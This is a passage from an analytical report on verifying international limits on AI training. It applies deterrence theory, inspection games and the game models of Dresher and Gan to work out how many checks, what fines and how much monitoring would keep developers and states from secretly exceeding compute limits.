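| 50% | 0.10 | 29 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 59 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 149 |

Warnings do more damage when a single leak reveals many checks. If somebody leaks the whole schedule, every check fails, so even a 5% chance of such a leak makes a 5% tolerance impossible to meet. A verifier can reduce this risk by choosing each check separately and shortly before it takes place, so that no complete schedule exists.

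Checks that follow from a published rule are especially easy to foresee. Epoch AI cites a broker's $120 million order of Nvidia chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by the company's staff, which was meant to confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still includes the 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted to China. Fixed rules guarantee that large orders get attention, but the verifier should give such checks a lower d than surprise visits. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow random inspections as well as visits to suspicious sites.

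Continuous monitoring, such as with a power meter or a camera, avoids the problem of timing, although the inspected party still knows that the instrument is there. Other checks have to allow for both advance warning and leakage. If the violator foresees half of the checks, and 4% of violations occur where the verifier cannot find them, the running example requires 44 checks. A D_u of 25% lowers that to 37 (own arithmetic).

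## How the penalty changes the detection probability needed

The 14 checks in the running example, and the larger numbers needed when there is leakage or advance warning, are for catching a party that has already decided to cheat. A heavy enough penalty may deter a party from cheating, and deterrence can take far fewer checks.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that an undetected violation earns the inspected party G, that a detected one earns nothing and costs F, and that complying neither earns nor costs anything. The violator escapes with probability 1 − D and pays the penalty with probability D, so a violation is worth on average

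(1 − D)G − D × F

A risk-neutral party, which cares only about this average, complies if it is zero or less. Solving for D gives the deterrence condition:

D ≥ G / (G + F)

Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters. The table applies the condition to the running example (own arithmetic).

| Standard | Overall detection probability needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, penalty nine times the gain | 10% | 1 |
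| Deterrence, penalty equal to the gain | 50% | 4 |
| Deterrence, penalty a quarter of the gain | 80% | 8 |
| Tolerance of 5%, whatever the penalty | 95% | 14 |

ReplayAudit has only a 5% chance of drawing a single false record among 200, but that would deter a developer if the penalty were 19 times the gain. Deterrence can also work where no number of ordinary checks meets the tolerance. If the verifier has a 25% chance of finding a hidden site, a violator there will usually escape, but a penalty of three times the gain makes the attempt unprofitable on average (own arithmetic).

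The economic version of this reasoning comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In his formula, a convicted offender pays the fine but keeps the proceeds, so a risk-neutral offender complies when the chance of conviction times the fine (D × F) is at least the gain from the offence (G). Doubling the fine then makes up for halving the chance of conviction. Police and courts are expensive and higher fines are not, so the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine.

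Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment did. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk rather than being risk-neutral. There appear to be no comparable data on AI developers or states. If they like risk too, deterring them takes a higher D than the condition gives.

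Cryptographers use a similar idea. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe an opponent who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which they believe is common in business and diplomacy. Their protocols guarantee that the honest side notices any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, the "deterrence factor". In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. By the deterrence condition, the basic version deters cheating if the penalty is at least equal to the gain, and the ten-copy version does so if the penalty is at least a ninth of the gain (own arithmetic).

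### When the violator keeps part of the gain

A trained model is a file, and a developer can copy it before inspectors arrive. The verifier may then have the chips removed and the known copies deleted without being sure that no others exist. Let κ be the share of the gain that the violator keeps after detection. A detected violation is now worth κG − F, and the condition becomes

D ≥ G / ((1 − κ)G + F)

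Becker's offender keeps everything, so κ is 1. If F is smaller than κG, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no detection probability deters violations, because even a violator certain to be caught gains more than they lose. The table shows the number of checks needed at a detection rate of 0.2 (own arithmetic).

| Penalty | Nothing kept | Half of the gain kept | All of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
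| Nine times the gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the gain | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Equal to the gain | 4 | 5 | No number is enough |
| A quarter of the gain | 8 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Retained gains hardly matter when the penalty is very large, but they can stop a moderate penalty from deterring violations. For a training limit, κ probably depends on when the verifier finds the run. A developer stopped early can keep only a partly trained model, while one caught after training ends may keep the whole model and everything its staff learned from training it.

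### Deterrence or tolerance

Deterrence lowers the chance that a party attempts a violation, and the tolerance limits the chance that an attempt escapes detection. The chance of an undetected violation is the product of the two:

P(undetected violation) = P(attempt) × (1 − D)

With a penalty equal to the gain, four checks are enough to deter a risk-neutral party. A party that violates the limit anyway has a 41% chance of escaping detection. If one party in ten cannot be deterred, the chance that any given party violates the limit undetected is 4.1% with four checks and 0.4% with 14 (own arithmetic).

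Some developers violate a limit without weighing the penalty, because they miscount their FLOP or their staff start a forbidden run without permission. A larger fine would not deter these violations.

Other parties weigh the penalty and still prefer to cheat because they would lose so much by complying. Suppose that a party loses X by complying, for example because a rival that it believes to be cheating pulls ahead. Deterrence then requires D ≥ (G + X)/(G + F). If the penalty equals the gain and X is half the gain, the verifier needs seven checks instead of four. If X is larger than F, even certain detection does not deter the party, since it expects to lose more by complying than by being caught (own arithmetic).

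The party must also believe that the penalty will be imposed. If it thinks that a detected violation has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to punishment, a penalty of nine times the gain counts as 0.9 times the gain, and the verifier needs four checks instead of one (own arithmetic). Very severe penalties are especially easy to doubt. Becker mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict. Governments may likewise be unwilling to impose sanctions that also hurt their own economies. A violator may also underestimate D. The verifier has good reasons to keep its methods secret, but a party that does not know how well those methods work may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

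Punishment usually requires convincing someone other than the verifier. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. It proposes protocols that produce a certificate of the violation for others to examine. A verifier of training limits has the same problem if its evidence comes from secret intelligence, so the penalty a violator effectively faces may be much smaller than the one in the treaty.

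Deterrence is a reasonable standard when each violation does limited harm and a court can reach the violator, as with late or incomplete reports. A tolerance is more appropriate when no penalty could undo the harm. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee, for example, does not stop an adversary who decides to cheat from learning the other side's secrets. Huber's 37% chance of catching someone who hides five warheads in orbit would deter if the penalty were 1.7 times the gain (own arithmetic), but anyone who tried would probably succeed. A treaty between rival states should base the number of checks on the tolerance, with deterrence as extra protection, because the penalty is uncertain and the violator may keep most of the gain.

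### The one-period inspection game

The deterrence condition treats D as fixed, but a verifier also decides whether inspecting is worthwhile. In a one-month model, the verifier chooses whether to inspect and the party chooses whether to violate, neither knowing the other's choice. An inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 1 unit and always reveals any violation. An undetected violation lowers the verifier's payoff by 20 units.

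| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | Party 0, verifier −1 | Party −F, verifier −1 |
| Verifier does not inspect | Party 0, verifier 0 | Party G, verifier −20 |

The party complies if it expects an inspection, but a verifier that expects compliance has no reason to pay for one. Without inspections, the party is tempted to violate the limits, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. So no pair of fixed choices is stable, and in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

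The party is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection rate is G/(G + F), where G is the gain from violating and F is the penalty. The verifier is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the certain cost of an inspection, 1, equals the violation rate multiplied by 20, so the violation rate is 5%. This rate does not depend on the penalty, so raising the penalty from one to nine times the gain lowers the inspection rate from 50% to 10% but leaves the violation rate at 5%. Because the verifier inspects less, the chance of an undetected violation rises from 2.5% to 4.5% (own arithmetic).

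Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for police and speeding drivers. He calls the usual view of penalties the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone, because it treats a rational opponent like the weather, which doesn't react to what people do. Police do react, by patrolling less when people stop speeding. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations until the police notice and patrol less. He finds that rewards for obeying the law also lower the enforcement rate and leave the violation rate unchanged.

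In the example, halving the cost of an inspection would lower the violation rate to 2.5%. The rate would also fall if the verifier had more to gain from catching a violator.

When inspections are imperfect, the verifier has to inspect more often. If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection. Four checks that each have a detection rate of 0.2 catch a violation 59% of the time, so the verifier would have to make all four in 85% of months. A single check would not be enough even if made every month, because it would catch a violation only 20% of the time (own arithmetic).

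### A verifier that commits in advance

Tsebelis's result depends on the verifier being free to stop inspecting. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, summarises the reply by the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, who argue that the police announce a policy first and then stick to it, even when a particular patrol no longer seems worthwhile. Under that assumption, penalties do affect crime.

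Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the argument for inspections, building on 1966 work by the game theorist Michael Maschler. The verifier publicly commits to the equilibrium inspection rate, G/(G + F), which makes the party indifferent between complying and violating. If the party chose to violate, the verifier could announce a slightly higher rate, at which complying is strictly better, so the only stable outcome is that the party always complies.

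The table compares the two situations in the example above (own arithmetic).

| | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Violation rate without commitment | 5% | 5% |
| Violation rate with commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier's average cost without commitment | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier's average cost with commitment | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A higher penalty saves the verifier money on inspections. It keeps the whole saving if it can commit, but without commitment, losses from undetected violations cancel the saving out. The party's average payoff is zero in every case, so it has no reason to object to the announcement.

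Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir conclude in *Inspection Games* (1995) that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections. Von Stengel explains that the verifier is the one who can lead because the inspected party has a duty to obey the rule and cannot openly announce that it will break it.

Economists still disagree about how far the original result holds. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defended it with two further models, and Kirstein finds, in a model of doping in sport, that heavier punishment does not increase compliance. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading for tax evasion. Franckx takes a middle position. In his model, the party chooses among several degrees of violation, and the agency cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. Small changes in the fines affect only the inspection rate, but large ones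 can change which violations the party considers. For a training limit, a fine that rises steeply with the excess might therefore keep violations small without making them rarer. Franckx also shows that if catching even the worst violator is worth less to the agency than an inspection costs, the agency never inspects and fines have no effect.

A verifier facing a few AI developers should be better able to commit to an inspection rate than a police force watching millions of drivers. Keeping that commitment will be difficult after several years in which inspections find nothing, because they will look like a waste of money. A treaty can make a minimum inspection rate binding and fund it in advance. Von Stengel suggests a roulette wheel or another random device whose probability both sides can verify. If the verifier uses it separately for each month, the inspected party learns the rate but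 not the dates.

### What existing fines could deter

The maximum fines in the American laws are small. California's SB 53 allows fines for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

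California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $140 million, so the penalty for a first violation would have been up to $14 million (own arithmetic).

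The table shows what such fines would achieve if the laws capped training. It assumes a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 0.2 probability of detection per check, and a violation that earns 1% or 10% of that revenue (own arithmetic).

| Rule | Maximum fine | Checks to deter a gain of $100 million | Checks to deter a gain of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 21 | 31 |
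| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 16 | 27 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $14 million | 10 | 20 |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 2 | 7 |

Under the two current American laws, deterring this developer would take more than the 14 checks that meet the 5% tolerance, so the fines would add almost nothing to the verifier's protection. If the developer kept more than 1% of a $100 million gain after being caught, SB 53's maximum fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European fine would deter a violation worth $100 million even if the developer kept the whole gain, but not one worth $1 billion if the developer kept more than 30% of the gain.

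A fixed maximum fine also deters less as developers grow. New York's law now applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer just above that threshold, a gain of 1% of revenue is about $5 million, and with a $1 million fine, nine checks would deter the developer from seeking that gain (own arithmetic). A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, while one set as a percentage of computing cost grows with the size of the run but shrinks as computation becomes cheaper.

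Lawyers differ on whether the American fines are large. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls SB 53's $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance, while the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". Both can be right, because developers gain much more from some violations than from others. A developer that fails to publish a document may save only $200,000, and a single check would be enough to deter it (own arithmetic), but a forbidden training run could earn hundreds of times the fine.

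Fines are only part of F. A violator may also lose customers, government contracts or access to chips, and the proposed American ban would add prison sentences. Such losses could be far larger than $1 million, but a verifier can't include them in F until it knows they would follow a violation. The legal maximum also overstates the fine for less severe violations, since both American laws tie the amount to severity.

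### Do larger fines discourage participation?

If higher penalties reduce the number of checks needed, a treaty could set very high penalties. The usual objection is that states would then refuse to join and companies would move elsewhere.

The objection is weak if verifiers never make mistakes, because a party that intends to comply would never pay the fine. It becomes stronger when they do. Let A be the probability that an honest party receives the penalty by mistake, and B the benefit of joining after the costs of compliance. An honest, risk-neutral party joins only if B is at least A × F, so the penalty can be no larger than

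F ≤ B / A

Suppose that each of 14 checks has a false-alarm rate of 1% and that every alarm leads to the penalty. An honest party then has a 13% chance of being punished and joins only if the penalty is less than 7.6 times its benefit from joining. If a replay follows each alarm and lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.03% per check, the penalty can be more than 200 times the benefit (own arithmetic). The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that avoiding false alarms is clearly in the interest of both sides. Avoiding them also helps deterrence, because complying is less attractive to a party that may be punished anyway.

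Recent legislation offers some support for the objection. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The governor had pressed for much lower penalties, the New York Law Journal reports. These cases show that large fines are hard to enact, but not that developers would have left. The bills also changed in other ways; for example, SB 53 does not require the annual independent audits that SB 1047 would have required.

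Companies also have less freedom than states to opt out. A company that wants to sell in California or the European Union has to accept the local rules, and leaving would usually cost it more than an unlikely fine. A state can decline to sign a treaty or withdraw from one, so the objection is stronger for states. States may also fear that a rival will misuse the procedure to accuse them falsely, which raises their estimate of A regardless of the checks' true error rate.

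Raising the detection probability instead of the penalty avoids the risk of imposing a larger penalty by mistake, but each extra check exposes more of the party's secrets. A state that has valuable secrets and trusts the verifier to be fair may therefore prefer a high penalty and few checks, while one that distrusts the verifier may prefer a lower penalty and more checks.

Rewards are another way to make joining attractive. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies an inspector who cannot use payments or fines and must keep the other side willing to take part. If the inspector can commit fully, the best scheme inspects some parties at random and rewards those found to have reported truthfully. A treaty might offer easier access to chips to members that pass an inspection. A party caught cheating would lose that access as well as pay the fine, so the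 reward would increase the penalty for cheating and make membership more valuable to honest parties.

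## Spending a limited number of inspections over time

When a treaty fixes the number of inspections per year, the verifier has to decide when to use them. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have needed to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

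If each visit had a detection rate of 0.2, three visits would catch a violation 49% of the time and seven would catch it 79% of the time. To reduce the chance of missing a violation to 5%, each visit would need a detection rate of 0.63 with three visits or 0.35 with seven (own arithmetic). These figures are too favourable if the violator can count the visits and wait until none are left.

### Dresher's game

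Dresher studied this problem at RAND during the test-ban talks, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). His verifier has a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed number of periods. Avenhaus and Krieger write in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that this was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

Suppose L periods and n inspections remain. In each period, the verifier decides whether to inspect, and the inspected party decides whether to violate. The party violates at most once, and an inspection always detects a violation committed in the same period. The verifier scores +1 for a catch, −1 for a miss and 0 if the party never violates, and the party's score is the negative of the verifier's. The party sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left.

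Let V(L, n) be the verifier's average score when both sides play as well as they can. The score depends on what happens in the current period:

| | Party complies now | Party violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | V(L − 1, n − 1) | +1 |
| Verifier does not inspect | V(L − 1, n) | −1 |

If no inspections are left, the party violates without being caught, so V(L, 0) is −1. If there is an inspection for every remaining period, the party complies and V is 0. All other values follow by working backwards from these two cases.

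With two periods and one inspection, a verifier that inspects a compliant party in the first period has no inspection left for the second and scores −1. If it saves the inspection, the party will comply in the second period too, because the verifier can still inspect, and the score is 0. As in the one-period game, both sides have to choose at random. If the verifier inspects in the first period with probability p, its average score is −p when the party complies in that period and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, when the party violates. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the value of the game is −1/3.

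The party also violates in the first period with probability 1/3. If it waits and sees the verifier use the inspection, it violates in the second period without risk. Overall, the party violates undetected 44% of the time, complies throughout 44% of the time and is caught 11% of the time (own arithmetic).

### More periods and more inspections

Dresher found a general formula for the value. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a, and let s(L, n) be the sum C(L, 0) + C(L, 1) + … + C(L, n). Then

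V(L, n) = −C(L − 1, n) / s(L, n)

Von Stengel also gives the probability with which the verifier should inspect in the current period, s(L − 1, n − 1) / s(L, n). With one inspection to use over 12 months, the verifier should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and the last month with probability 2/13.

Von Stengel also extends the game to a party that plans several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. The best inspection probabilities stay the same if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. This is useful because a verifier doesn't know whether it has already missed a violation.

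### Hiding which inspections are left

If the violator cannot see the inspections, the verifier can inspect n of the L periods, chosen at random. It then catches a violation in any given period with probability n/L, for an average score of 2n/L − 1. If this score is zero or more, the party gains nothing on average by violating, and the value of the game is 0. The table compares the two versions over 12 months (own arithmetic).

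| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of inspecting in the first month, if the party sees inspections | Value if the party sees inspections | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | 45% | −0.10 | 0 |

Six hidden inspections a year are enough to deter a party whose penalty equals its gain, since they give a 50% chance of detection in any month. If the party can see the inspections, six are too few, because it will know if the verifier has used them all before the year ends.

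Avenhaus and Krieger note that an operator can see on-site inspections but may not see surveillance by instruments or from a distance. Similarly, a verifier of a training limit cannot hide a visit to a data centre, but it may be able to hide which power readings or job records it has examined, as the verifier in SciCheck hides its draws.

A treaty could also replace the fixed quota with a fixed probability of inspection. If the verifier tossed a coin each month to decide whether to inspect, it would make six inspections a year on average, and the inspected party could not use past inspections to predict the next one. The parties would have to accept that the number varies from year to year and would exceed eight in about 7% of years (own arithmetic).

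If the quota must stay fixed and visible, the verifier can still gain by committing to its inspection probabilities in advance. Von Stengel shows that the inspected party then complies as long as any inspections remain. With two periods and one inspection, commitment lowers the chance of an undetected violation from 44% to 33% (own arithmetic). The remaining 33% comes from cases where the verifier uses its only inspection in the first period, because commitment cannot then deter a violation in the second.

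All these results assume that an inspection never misses a violation. At a detection rate of 0.2, even monthly inspections would deter a party that could complete its violation in one month only if the penalty was at least four times the gain (own arithmetic).

### Quotas in the INF and New START treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections. The quota fell over 13 years. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The table shows how high each inspection's detection rate would have to be to meet a 5% tolerance within a year, if the inspections were independent (own arithmetic).

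| Quota | Inspections a year | Detection rate needed per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| INF, years 1 to 3 | 20 | 0.14 |
| INF, years 4 to 8 | 15 | 0.18 |
| INF, years 9 to 13 | 10 | 0.26 |
| New START, all sites | 18 | 0.15 |
| New START, bases with deployed weapons | 10 | 0.26 |
| New START, other sites | 8 | 0.31 |

New START's total of 18 inspections was close to the INF Treaty's highest quota, but only eight or ten of them could detect a violation that was visible at only one kind of site. The INF quota fell after the first three years, by which time the two sides had destroyed the banned missiles and inspectors mainly had to confirm that none had returned. An AI treaty would probably need a quota that rises over time, because the stock of chips keeps growing and each inspection covers a smaller share of it.

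Neither treaty relied on inspections alone. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I, an earlier treaty on long-range weapons, scores 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. The score combines six factors, including the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. It does not include the annual number of inspections, so a high score does not show that a treaty's inspection quota is large enough.

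Wan and colleagues attribute these treaties' high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict verification. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be harder to justify than reporting duties, which suggests that a quota for AI inspections might start small.

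### Finding a violation in time

A quota sets the number of inspections per year, but a violation that begins in January may not be found until December. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between a verifier that aims to find a violation as early as possible and one that aims to find it within a critical time, after which the violator has achieved its goal. The response window w is such a critical time. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

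Suppose that while a violation lasts, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance of no finding within the window is e^(−mw), so the verifier detects the violation in time with probability

D = 1 − e^(−mw)

To keep the chance of a late or missed detection to β, the verifier needs

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

For a 5% tolerance, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the rate must produce an average of three findings per window. If the verifier makes its checks at random times, m is the number of checks per month multiplied by the detection rate d. The running example then needs 15 checks per window (own arithmetic), one more than the usual 14, because random timing sometimes puts fewer checks in the window than average.

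The table shows what a 5% tolerance would require for windows as long as the IAEA's timeliness goals for nuclear material (own arithmetic).

| Material | IAEA timeliness goal | Findings needed per month | Checks per month at d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 1 month | 3 | 15 |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 3 months | 1 | 5 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 1 year | 0.25 | 1.25 |

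A verifier can meet these goals and still be too late, because a month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts.

For AI, a violator can shorten the detection window by using more chips. Suppose that a forbidden run takes 30 days and that the other side needs the last ten to respond. The verifier then has 20 days to find the run and needs about 22 checks a month at a detection rate of 0.2. If the violator uses twice as many chips and finishes in 15 days, the window shrinks to five days, and the verifier needs about 90 checks a month. When the checks sample individual chips, doubling the chips also roughly doubles the detection rate, but the verifier still needs about 45 checks a month (own arithmetic). Shavit's result that a violator gains nothing by using more chips for less time therefore does not hold when the response has to come before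 the run ends.

### Gan's model of an agreement to pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the response window with the penalty and the cost of monitoring. In the paper's model, two rival countries, one six months ahead, agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is twice its original lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas are left to spread as the gap closes. In the basic version, a leader that discovers the violation can restart immediately, so the follower's window is the full 12 months. Gan assumes that a secret advance by the leader also leaves a 12-month window.

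Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at another 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances and the other doesn't respond. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Gan sets its probability at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
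|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would each get if neither advanced. If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the other country does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible.

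A violator gets a payoff of 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 otherwise, while complying is worth 2.5. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. This is the deterrence condition with a gain of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.5, both relative to complying. With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

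The upper bound is the most monitoring the countries are willing to pay for. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Since pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only when the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound. Even then, it is not certain, because racing is also an equilibrium, in which each country advances because it expects the other to.

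### How the window shrinks

The countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. In the table, the first three columns are Gan's results, and the last two are this report's calculations.

| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Detection probability at the most both would pay for | Monitoring needed for β = 5%, as a multiple of that maximum |
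|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 49% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 43% | 5.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 38% | 6.3 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 33% | 7.6 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 27% | 9.4 |

Deterrence always requires a 32% chance of detection. At month 18.9, the window falls below 6.9 months, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for no longer provides that chance, and the agreement loses its support. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years.

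The date when support ends is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends support to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Support ends at month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If both sides also committed to the same safety research, verified along with the pause, cooperation would be more valuable and support would last until month 25.5.

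Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the baseline cost. If the two countries are equally capable, a violator is ahead as soon as it starts. Monitoring can then deter violations only if a small lead is not decisive. If a violator needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, support for the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

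### What a 5% tolerance would take

The table converts the monitoring rates at the start of the pause into checks with a detection rate of 0.2 (own arithmetic).

| Standard | Chance of detection within 12 months | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to deter | 32% | 1.9 |
| The most both would pay for | 49% | 3.3 |
| Tolerance of 5% | 95% | 15 |

Two checks a year can deter a country whose payoffs match Gan's estimates and who weighs them correctly. Gan points out that a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Both sides would therefore have to trust the estimated payoffs much more than the inspections.

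For both countries to accept the monitoring that a 5% tolerance requires, its cost would have to fall from 27m to about 6m at the start of the pause, and to less than 3m after two years (own arithmetic). Automatic checks might reach that cost, but visits by inspectors probably would not. The gain from cooperation could also be larger than Gan assumes, but at the original cost it would have to be 6.7 at the start instead of 1.5, which is more than the value of 5 that Gan gives to survival and full control together (own arithmetic).

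### Assumed payoffs and missing costs

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and control. The 32%, the 49% and month 18.9 all depend on these choices. The shrinking window is less arbitrary because it follows from growing computing power, but its length still depends on an assumed scenario for the follower.

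Using that scenario's own risks changes the result, because a race then has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather fall behind than restart the race, so its threat to do so is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but support for the agreement ends at month 10.4.

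Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the simulation a leader that waits through the full three-year pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only that level matters, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive, and the leader would have much more time to respond.

In the model, every finding is true, but in practice a false one could restart the race. If false findings occurred once every ten years on average, there would be a 26% chance of at least one during a three-year pause (own arithmetic). The verifier would need time to confirm each finding, which would shorten the window further.

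Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. For a verifier, the most important omission is the harm from exposing secrets. If that harm added more than 20m to each country's cost of 27m, the agreement would have no support even on the first day (own arithmetic). Daley argues that states will judge this harm by what a rival may later learn from stored data using better AI. They may then restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain and leads it to demand more intrusive checks. Better monitoring technology could therefore make each check more informative and still reduce the number of checks that states will accept.
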